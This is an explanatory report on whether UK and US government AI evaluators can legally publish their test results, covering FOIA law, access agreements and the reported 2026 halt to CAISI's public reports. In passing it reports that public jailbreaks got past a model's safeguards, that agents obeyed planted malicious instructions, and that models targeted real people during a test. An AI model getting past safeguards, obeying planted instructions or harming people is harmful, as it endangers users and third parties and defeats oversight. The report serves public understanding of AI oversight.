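# Legal guarantees that government evaluators of AI models can publish their findings

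## What government evaluators report, and how a finding can be blocked or softened

A government evaluator of artificial intelligence is a public body that tests AI models made by private companies (the developers) and reports on what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building a testing team since November 2023. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by the time of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Other countries have similar bodies, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts ten member institutes in the joint tests published by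 the evaluators' international network.

Most of this testing happens because the developer agrees to it in a contract or memorandum called an access agreement. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that announces CAISI's agreements, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House finalised a wider framework for testing the most capable models that August, but it is also voluntary, and according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the public had still not seen it in September. A developer's consent to a test does not settle who will read the results, which leaves open the legal question of what, if anything, would stop a developer or the evaluator's own government from keeping an unwelcome result from the public.

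### What a pre-deployment evaluation produces

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before the public can use it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute describes several methods. Automated question sets measure what a model knows, and a language model grades the answers against expert-written rubrics. In agent tasks, the model uses software tools to work through many steps alone, often to find a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand. "Uplift" studies compare people who have a model's help with people who have only, say, a search engine.

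The institute says its lightest round of testing, which is all automated, takes one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting, while the deepest can take several weeks. It calls tight timelines before release a key challenge and warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone. A developer that hands over a model ten days before launch therefore limits how much the evaluator can say with confidence, even without editing the report.

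Evaluators share some of what they learn only with the developer. When the first US agreements began in 2024, NIST announced that the institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. In a later notice about security problems that CAISI had found in the two companies' systems, NIST referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the improvements that followed. The companies chose what to include in those posts, though the posts may be accurate.

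### Why dependence on access invites caution

An evaluator that relies on voluntary access needs the developer's goodwill again in a few months, when the next model is ready. If a harsh report hurts the developer, it can respond by giving the evaluator a later start, fewer technical details, or no access next time. The evaluator's staff know this before they write the first draft. UK AISI lists both checking developers' claims and acting as a "constructive partner" to developers among the purposes of independent testing. Both aims are sensible, but they conflict when the finding is bad.

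Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation partly by the evaluator's ability to communicate findings without undue influence from the developer. They draw on work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers dependent on industry infrastructure face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access, even where nobody censors them. This argument is about incentives and does not document a case of a government institute softening a finding. Governments also have some leverage because they buy AI systems, can legislate, and have testers who can bring classified knowledge of threats that a company lacks. A developer that shut out a national evaluator might face political consequences. The balance of leverage between governments and developers probably varies by government and over time.

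Outsiders can seldom tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually grant outside testers non-public access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Self-restraint is even harder to detect, because if an evaluator never drafts a criticism, there is no deleted text to find.

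### How a finding gets lost

Suppose an evaluator tests a model that its developer plans to launch on 1 June. With the safeguards an ordinary customer would have, the model completes 7 of 10 multi-step network intrusion tasks. The evaluator drafts a sentence giving that score and the model's name. The developer asks the evaluator to replace the number with "some tasks", remove the name, and publish after launch. These are three of at least seven ways the finding could fail to reach the public intact.

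| Method | What happens in the example | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The developer declines to give access before launch | Nothing, because no result exists |
| Narrowed scope | The developer offers a chat window without software tools, so the intrusion tasks cannot run | A report about chat answers |
| Veto | The developer or a superior in government stops the report | Nothing, though officials know the score |
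| Redaction | The report comes out with a black bar over the score | A visible gap |
| Delay | The report comes out in mid-July | The true score, six weeks after customers began using the model |
| Removal of the name | "A frontier model completed 7 of 10 tasks" | A true score that no customer can act on |
| Softer wording | "The model completed some tasks" | A sentence equally true of 2 tasks and of 9 |

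A rule that covers only publication does not address refusal or narrowed scope, because both happen before there is a finding to suppress. Redaction is in one respect the most transparent method in the table, because readers can see that something is missing and ask about it.

The developer could give a respectable reason for each of its three requests. The test network had no human defenders, so "7 of 10" might alarm people unduly. The model's name is a commercial secret until June. A warning before launch might tell attackers which product to try first. But if all three requests were granted, the public would read in July only that an unnamed model completed some tasks. Nobody could tell from this that a product already on sale can carry out most of the network intrusions it was tested on.

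Some of the edits a developer wants are legitimate and shouldn't count as softening. If the developer shows that the model passed two of the seven tasks only because the answers had leaked into its training data, the evaluator should publish the correct figure, 5 of 10. If the draft describes an attack in enough detail to copy, cutting the description protects the public and doesn't change the score. Brundage and colleagues argue similarly that, with private auditors, companies should get a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions.

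### Duty, permission and consent

A publication duty is a legal rule that requires the evaluator to publish its findings. A publication permission lets the evaluator or its superior decide whether to publish, so an official who does not publish the 7-of-10 result breaks no law.

From 1955 the US Veterans Administration (VA) tested manufacturers' hearing aids to decide which to buy for veterans. A statute provided that the head of the VA "may make available to any person the results of his research". The agency therefore had the power to publish the scores, but it kept them secret until a consumer group sued. The group won access to some of the scores in the Southern District of New York, in *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969).

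A government's access to models and its duty to publish vary independently. Access is voluntary if the developer may refuse or withdraw it, and compelled if the law lets the evaluator demand it. With compelled access and no duty to publish, a government can examine a model fully and tell the public nothing. If it has a strict duty to publish but only voluntary access, a developer that fears the result can refuse to take part. The VA raised that concern in court, predicting that manufacturers would submit fewer hearing aid models if it released its overall ratings. The judge found no concrete evidence for this and noted that the agency could buy the hearing aids instead, for a five-figure sum. An AI evaluator can't do the same before launch, because unreleased models aren't for sale.

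A developer can also take part in the drafting in two ways. In a comment period, it has a fixed time to suggest corrections or respond to the draft, but it cannot change the text. For example, the evaluator would publish its result of "7 of 10" alongside the developer's reply that the test network had no defenders. Under a consent clause, the evaluator may publish information from the developer only if the developer agrees. If the clause covers test results, or the parties read it that way, the developer can veto their publication. Even if the developer never refuses, an evaluator that needs its consent by a deadline will soften the wording to get it.

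The evaluator's own government could also veto publication, even if the developer favors it. A minister might want to avoid bad news about a national champion in the week of a trade summit, or a security agency might want a weakness kept quiet while it studies it. In 2026, Trump administration officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. Contract terms that bind the developer don't protect the evaluator against such an order, and a statute that shields the evaluator from ministers doesn't remove a clause requiring the developer's consent to publish.

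### Company information in official hands

Even where no agreement mentions publication, the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose certain business information "to any extent not authorized by law". This information includes trade secrets and a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". In the version the New York court quoted in 1969, the penalty was a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both, plus loss of the job. The Act covers what officials learn through "any examination or investigation" by their department, as well as what a company gives them. A cautious government lawyer would notice that this wording could describe a model evaluation.

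The limit comes from another statute, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone the right to request federal records, subject to exemptions. It does not require an agency to write a report. Exemption 4 covers "trade secrets and commercial or financial information obtained from a person" if the information is privileged or confidential, and "person" here includes companies. By itself, an exemption allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. But as the Department of Justice explains in its guide to the Act, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in 1987 that the Trade Secrets Act reaches at least as far as Exemption 4, so an agency generally must withhold what the exemption allows it to withhold. Conversely, a House committee reported in the 1970s that the Trade Secrets Act gives no ground for withholding material that falls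 outside Exemption 4, because FOIA itself then authorises the disclosure. Whether an evaluator may publish a score therefore depends almost entirely on whether Exemption 4 covers it.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for Department of Agriculture data on food retailers, the Supreme Court widened that exemption. For 45 years courts had mostly asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm to the company that supplied the information, or would impair the government's ability to get such information in future. The Court dropped the harm test and applied the ordinary meaning of "confidential". Information qualifies at least where it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

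The change affects voluntary AI testing less than it might seem, because the D.C. Circuit had already decided in 1992 that information a company volunteers is confidential if the company does not customarily release it. Under either rule, a developer's account of how its safeguards work is very likely protected. The Congressional Research Service, in *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019), noted that stronger protection could have the benefit of making companies more willing to share information. Agencies that refuse a request must also show that release would foreseeably harm an interest the exemption protects, though courts disagree on whether the loss of secrecy is enough harm.

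A government would give a developer any assurance of confidentiality in the access agreement. Several trial courts have held that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if the agency announced beforehand that it would disclose the information. An access agreement therefore weakens the developer's legal position if it gives notice of publication, and strengthens it if it promises secrecy.

### Whether the government's own test result counts

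These protections apply to information "obtained from a person". Government staff produced the score of 7 out of 10 by running the test themselves, and the closest precedent for such a result is the hearing-aid case. The VA argued that its test data fell under Exemption 4. The judge disagreed because the agency had obtained only the hearing aids from outside and had produced the data with its own "personnel and expertise and equipment". It made no difference that manufacturers had supplied the samples free. The judge also rejected the Trade Secrets Act argument, because anyone with the right laboratory could have run the same tests.

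Later rulings support this reading. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit limited Exemption 4 to information generated outside the government. In 2010 another appeals court ordered the release of a public lender's records of its loans to banks. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the lender had generated the records itself, even though a reader could "back into" information about the borrower. Two other decisions in the department's guide are relevant to objections a developer might raise. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that facts about an airbag's features and performance are not trade secrets, because they concern the finished product rather than how it is made. In 2013 a trial court held that information does not become commercial just because it could damage a company's reputation.

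Other court decisions would help a developer argue against publication. Its lawyers would start with a 2004 case in which the appeals court for the western states treated federal inspectors' observations of a company's raisins (weight, colour, size, sugar content and moisture), made during visits to its plant, as information obtained from the company. In a case about an aircraft manufacturer, a court protected the aviation regulator's own comments from disclosure because outsiders could have used them to work out what the manufacturer had submitted. Another court found that government research was not truly independent because it relied so heavily on a company's data.

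None of these rulings concerns an AI model, so applying them takes some guesswork. The bare score looks safest to publish, especially if the evaluator wrote the tasks and ran them on its own machines. If the tests ran on the developer's servers and its engineers adjusted the set-up, the facts are closer to the raisin case. Explaining that the model gave way because a filter reads only a user's first message would reveal the design of a safeguard, and the evaluator probably could not publish that without permission if it had learned the design from the developer. Once a model is on sale, anyone with the skill can repeat a test run with the safeguards on, just as any laboratory could have tested a hearing aid. Before launch, nobody else can run the test, and the developer may be keeping the model's existence private, so a request for delay has a legal footing that a request for "some tasks"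 lacks.

It is less certain whether a company's name can be withheld than whether the number can. In 2015 a court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the identities of companies in a pilot security programme because disclosure could affect them commercially. The D.C. Circuit took a stricter view in a 2023 case about contractors' names, ruling that commercial consequences alone do not make a name commercial information.

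Consumers Union also got only part of what it asked for. The judge found that no exemption covered any of the records, but weighed the benefits and harms of disclosure and ordered the VA to release only the raw scores. The VA could withhold its combined quality ratings, which might have misled buyers, and its scoring formula, which manufacturers could have used to design hearing aids that did well on the test. AI evaluators have the same reason to keep their test questions private.

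A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which federal laboratories often sign with companies, could undo most of this. The U.S. Code, in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, forbids disclosure of a partner's confidential information under such an agreement. It also lets the laboratory's director withhold results of the joint work for up to five years, including from FOIA requests, if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. The court in *Hitkansut LLC v. United States* recounts an earlier case in which the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, could withhold compilations on this basis. A spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as "updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding, in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). They could still be CRADAs, because the statute defines a CRADA by what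 each side contributes, not by its title. If an AI access agreement does qualify, officials could lawfully withhold the 7-of-10 score for up to five years, even though their own staff produced it.

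## The US centre's agreements and the 2026 halt to its public reports

In August 2024 the US institute that later became CAISI signed access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and by the end of that year it had published a report on a model from each company. By May 2026 it had agreements with five companies and had completed more than 40 evaluations. A month later the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. NIST announced the agreements without releasing their texts, so the best evidence about their publication terms is which findings were published and which were not.

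### The 2024 agreements and the reports on Claude and o1

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each agreement as a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. It does not mention publication of the results. Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes such memoranda as not legally binding. If that is right, neither side could have gone to court to enforce a clause permitting or forbidding publication. A promise of secrecy could still have strengthened a company's claim to a FOIA exemption.

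The first report, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, came out on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The two institutes had tested it jointly. The US team tried publicly available jailbreaks (inputs written to get past a model's safeguards), and in most cases they worked. The UK team also found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. Anthropic received these findings before release. Its customers learned on release day, from Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, that the two governments had tested the model, but they could not see the results until the report came out.

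The institutes heavily qualified the finding, describing it as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. In the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether any system was safe or appropriate for release. Both statements are defensible after a short test, but they also make the finding less awkward for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell who proposed them. The UK institute withheld all its biology results, as the report discloses. The institutes also planned longer tests after release, "as enabled by their agreements", but no report on such tests appears in NIST's list of the centre's notices from June 2026.

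A joint report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December 2024. The 2024 agreements therefore did not prevent the institute from publishing unfavourable findings about a named partner. Anthropic and OpenAI may still have had a veto and chosen not to use it.

### The May 2026 agreements and the deleted notice

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 policy programme. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

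NIST again did not mention publication. It said the agreements were for information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding "in government" of AI capabilities, and did not list informing the public as a purpose. Since neither version of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements is public, outsiders can't check whether the renegotiation removed a freedom to publish that the institute had used in 2024.

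The notice was online for less than a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that by 11 May the link led to an error page, and later to CAISI's site. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions. In August, CNN's Hadas Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, cited unnamed sources who said the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order that President Trump planned to sign.

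The deleted page was a press notice that contained no publication terms. Some later accounts describe its deletion as the removal of "documentation" about the agreements, which sounds as though the contracts had once been online. The deletion showed that the White House could take down something the centre had already published.

### Reports on partners and reports on Chinese models

In early June 2026, NIST's list of the centre's notices included two reports devoted to partners' models, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. There could be others, since the list omits a CAISI report from December 2025. CAISI had also published its notice about security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. This is still very little to have published from more than 40 evaluations.

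NIST did not explain what it counted as one evaluation, and some of the tests covered models that the developers had not released, so we can't conclude that CAISI suppressed 38 reports. A developer has a fair claim to secrecy about a product it may never sell. Companies can also publish a government's findings in their own release documents, but they rarely did so with CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the UK institute and none to CAISI.

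CAISI disclosed much more about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In December CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, although by DeepSeek's own figures it matched models only two months old.

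Publishing should be easier without an access agreement. These Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud processors. It needed no consent and received no secrets, and DeepSeek couldn't punish a harsh report by withholding its next model. From 2025 onwards, CAISI published three reports on Chinese models, and NIST's list includes none devoted to a partner's model, which fits this explanation.

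Politics explains the same record at least as well. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Lutnick used the first one to declare that "American AI dominates". OpenAI's gpt-oss allows a partial check, since CAISI could also download this open-weight model without permission. CAISI tested it in 2025 but used it only for comparison in the reports on Chinese models. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI partnered with CAISI on other models and gpt-oss was not OpenAI's strongest. Together with the two 2024 reports, though, it suggests that the government's choice of subject mattered more than the agreements did.

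The reports on Chinese models were more than advertising. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the V4 Pro results, and it reported that the model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. It also published scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6. As late as May 2026, then, the centre was publishing test results for its partners' models, as long as the report was about a Chinese model.

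### Executive Order 14409 and the order to stop

President Trump signed the planned order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. These agencies must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role.

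The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That access is subject to "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order leaves open whether those requirements cover the government's test results as well as the developer's secrets.

Under the order, the agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read this as letting the director decide when to share. The more natural reading is that the director decides which models cross the threshold, because the order uses the verb "determine" for the threshold and not for the sharing. On either reading, the sharing provision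 concerns developers and researchers, and the order never provides for release to the general public.

The order contains no clause requiring CAISI to stop publishing, and it preserves the authority that existing law gives to agencies. The halt came through a separate instruction, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed the Journal's account, from several people familiar with the matter, that the centre was to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. CNN's sources described broader restrictions. According to Hadas Gold, the White House told CAISI after the May deletion to step back and stop communicating with the public, and barred it from meetings with other agencies.

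These accounts come from unnamed sources and differ on whether the instruction was to pause or to stop. A pause would count as delay, but nobody has reported an end date. The testing continued, according to two people who spoke to Transformer in July, so officials could still learn how the models performed without the public being told.

### The security case

According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report, the instruction came amid worry that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Anthropic had already judged Mythos too dangerous for public release in April because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, by Sy and Hudgins, reported that the administration also forced the company to disable a new model on security grounds.

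A government could reasonably hold back some results in this situation. If a report showed that one model writes working attacks far better than its rivals, criminals would know which product to jailbreak and foreign spies would know which one to steal. CAISI's results could be especially sensitive because it often tests models without their safeguards, and so learns things that ordinary customers can't. An evaluator may also reach the same judgement with no reported order from above, as the UK institute did when it withheld its biology findings in 2024.

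This argument could justify withholding particular findings, perhaps for a limited time, but it doesn't easily justify withholding every public report. The May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered mathematics, natural science and running costs as well as hacking, and a score on olympiad mathematics doesn't help an attacker. Even for hacking, an evaluator could publish the score and leave out the method.

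Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed. CNN's sources said some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, while others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. A White House official told CNN that the president's team was working to balance innovation and security. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why reports on all subjects had to stop.

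### Two letters from Congress

Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted the security case and praised the NSA's expertise. He also argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", which would leave the administration to decide what is possible.

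On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick asking for the specific justification for removing the agreement documentation and blocking the assessment reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He requested answers by 1 September. Khanna pointed out that under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and propaganda "as appropriate", and objected that it no longer did so.

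Khanna was right about the censorship results, but they had disappeared from CAISI's reports before June. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American ones did. In December, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The V4 Pro report of 1 May 2026, published a month before the executive order, has no such section. CAISI had stopped either running the test or publishing the results, and it gave no reason in the report.

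Both men based their arguments mainly on competition with China, and neither asked for reports on particular American models. Their letters had no legal force, because a single senator or the senior minority member of a committee can ask an agency for an explanation but cannot compel one.

### What still came out after June

On 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's report, NIST posted the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, its newest model, a week earlier and was soon due to make the weights available for download. The assessment covers only hacking, where the case for secrecy is strongest.

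The evaluators had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a test on 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of these attacks.

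The text names Kimi K3 and an older Chinese model, GLM-5.2, but no American model. It describes the American ones only as the "most cyber-capable" and reports that the best two completed the simulated attack in six and seven of ten attempts. CAISI had named its American comparison models in May. It may have stopped doing so to avoid telling attackers which product to use, or to spare its partners unflattering publicity. A customer of an American developer could not learn from the text whether that developer's model was the one that succeeded seven times out of ten.

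This assessment may have been published despite the halt because its subject was Chinese, because the result favoured the United States, or because the UK institute co-authored it and listed it on its own site, where a White House instruction to CAISI had no force. The public evidence doesn't show which of these mattered. In mid-August, NIST's list of its AI notices included no other CAISI model evaluation from after June, but it did include a new testing programme from another NIST division, so the halt seems to have applied to the centre and not to NIST's AI work as a whole.

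On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This is consistent with the record for the autumn, but not for the whole period since June. NIST posted the assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July and updated it on 12 August. That assessment, written with a foreign government, was at least one exception to the halt.

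In the same story, two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and prominence. The centre was in a poor position to resist pressure. Its director in April, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, and Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST was still acting director in November.

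### The unpublished framework and the records lawsuit

The White House met its deadline for the voluntary testing framework at the start of August, but it would not describe the contents or identify who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had no plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details. Independent researchers and allied governments would then not know the rules for testing those companies' models.

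The secrecy drew objections from different political camps. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result. In October two Democratic senators asked the administration how much industry had influenced the framework, according to Ashley Gold's Semafor article *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

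On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices under FOIA. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported by early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Because the suit concerns the rules for testing, even a complete victory would not make any test results public.

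### Which existing rules could have resisted the order

NIST's founding statute, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, permits the publication of technical data but doesn't require it. The statute says that the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, "may" publish such data, acting through NIST's director. No statute defines CAISI's own responsibilities, as Transformer noted, though several bills before Congress would. A statutory duty to publish would have made a big difference, because a president can't lawfully order an agency to disobey a statute.

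Since a presidential memorandum of 2009, federal science agencies, including NIST, have adopted scientific integrity policies against political officials suppressing or altering findings. But these are internal rules, so a NIST scientist can complain only within the department, and the instruction to CAISI reportedly came from above the department. In May 2025 President Trump's order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" made a senior appointee in each agency responsible for handling alleged violations, which makes a complaint against the White House even less likely to succeed.

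The same 2025 order may contain the best existing argument for publication. It directs agency heads to publish the data and conclusions behind scientific information that they expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. An evaluation of a leading AI model would seem to qualify. But the order makes exceptions for national security and confidential business information, the two grounds on which an official would withhold an evaluation. Like most executive orders, it also gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

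Federal whistleblower law protects people more than reports. Since 2012 it has covered employees who disclose the censorship of research, if they reasonably believe the censorship will cause serious harm such as a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The law could protect an employee who revealed that someone had blocked an evaluation, but it would not authorise that employee to release classified results.

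FOIA is the only one of these rules that lets an outsider sue for the findings themselves. If the courts followed the hearing-aid ruling, the exemption for company information would not cover CAISI's own scores. The government could still rely on the exemptions for properly classified information and for drafts and internal deliberations, though agencies must usually release facts that they can separate from the deliberation. The classified benchmarking process in Executive Order 14409 will bring future cyber results under the exemption for classified information, even where no company secret is involved.

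CAISI's older, unclassified evaluations would therefore be the best ones to request. A requester could ask for completed reports on models already on sale and accept the removal of test questions and safeguard designs. The government would probably resist, and a ruling might take a year or more, by which time the developer would have replaced the model.

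## The UK institute, which publishes without a statute

UK AISI kept publishing after the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had targeted real people during one of its tests. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched simulated attacks more often than the company's earlier models. No law required the institute to publish either finding or barred a minister from blocking publication.

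### A research team inside a government department

On its website, UK AISI calls itself a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The website may be out of date, because the committee of MPs that reported on the institute's work in November 2026 oversees a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. As part of a department, the institute has no separate legal existence. Its officials act in the name of the cabinet minister in charge, who can overrule them on any matter, including a report. Ministers don't need a statute to publish research, so the institute can issue reports for as long as they let it. It has nothing like the statutory independence of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending.

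The institute has no legal power over developers either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it can't compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. That goodwill has given it unusual access. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

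The institute is also close to the head of government. UK AISI says its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In late November 2026 its two directors warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) aloud to MPs the day after it arrived, and the Prime Minister's Office (2026) published it that afternoon. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham said he "took considerable advice" before speaking. The public saw the warning because he decided to release it. If he had withheld it, the directors would have had no legal right to publish it without his approval.

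### The legislation that ministers promised

In 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology minister, promised a bill that would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The bill would also make the institute an "arm's-length" body, independent of the department, Tech Monitor reported. Ministers later backed away from this plan. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

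Kyle's bill would have helped with access and might have given the institute some independence from ministers. The degree of independence would have depended on the details, because British governments use "arm's-length body" for several arrangements, including agencies that legally remain part of a department. Neither change would by itself have required anyone to publish a test result.

The more recent proposals have the same gap. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten weaknesses in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. None of the ten headings concerns the institute's freedom to publish its findings. Burnham's principles for AI, which he announced to MPs along with the letter, include independent verification and transparency,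 by which he meant that developers should share what they know and report incidents quickly. Even with all the access these proposals envisage, an evaluator could still need a minister's permission to publish its findings.

### What the institute says about drafts and secrecy

In its 2024 account of its methods, the AI Security Institute says it needs enough time to report its results to the developer before launch. It doesn't say whether the developer also sees a draft of any public report, or who approves that report. It gives more detail about secrecy. Staff work in separate groups on a need-to-know basis and use one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release test. The institute also wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests, and it aims to explain its results to them without revealing its full methods.

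Before the UK institute receives a model, it writes and approves a test plan and a draft of the results report, including the kind of headline statements it expects to make. This practice could protect findings from being softened. If the plan calls for a score out of ten and the developer later asks the institute to report "some tasks" instead, staff can see that the request departs from an approved document. People outside the institute can't see this unless somebody publishes the plan.

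The access agreements might settle who makes the final decision on what the institute publishes. Its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes announcements of a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a collaboration with Microsoft, but as of late October 2026 none of the posts was the text of a testing agreement.

Guidance agreed with other governments may improve how an evaluator designs a test or writes up a score, but it gives nobody a right to publish that score. For example, in July 2026 the evaluators' international network issued a best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), says the document is meant to help third-party evaluators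 and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

### From unnamed models to named ones

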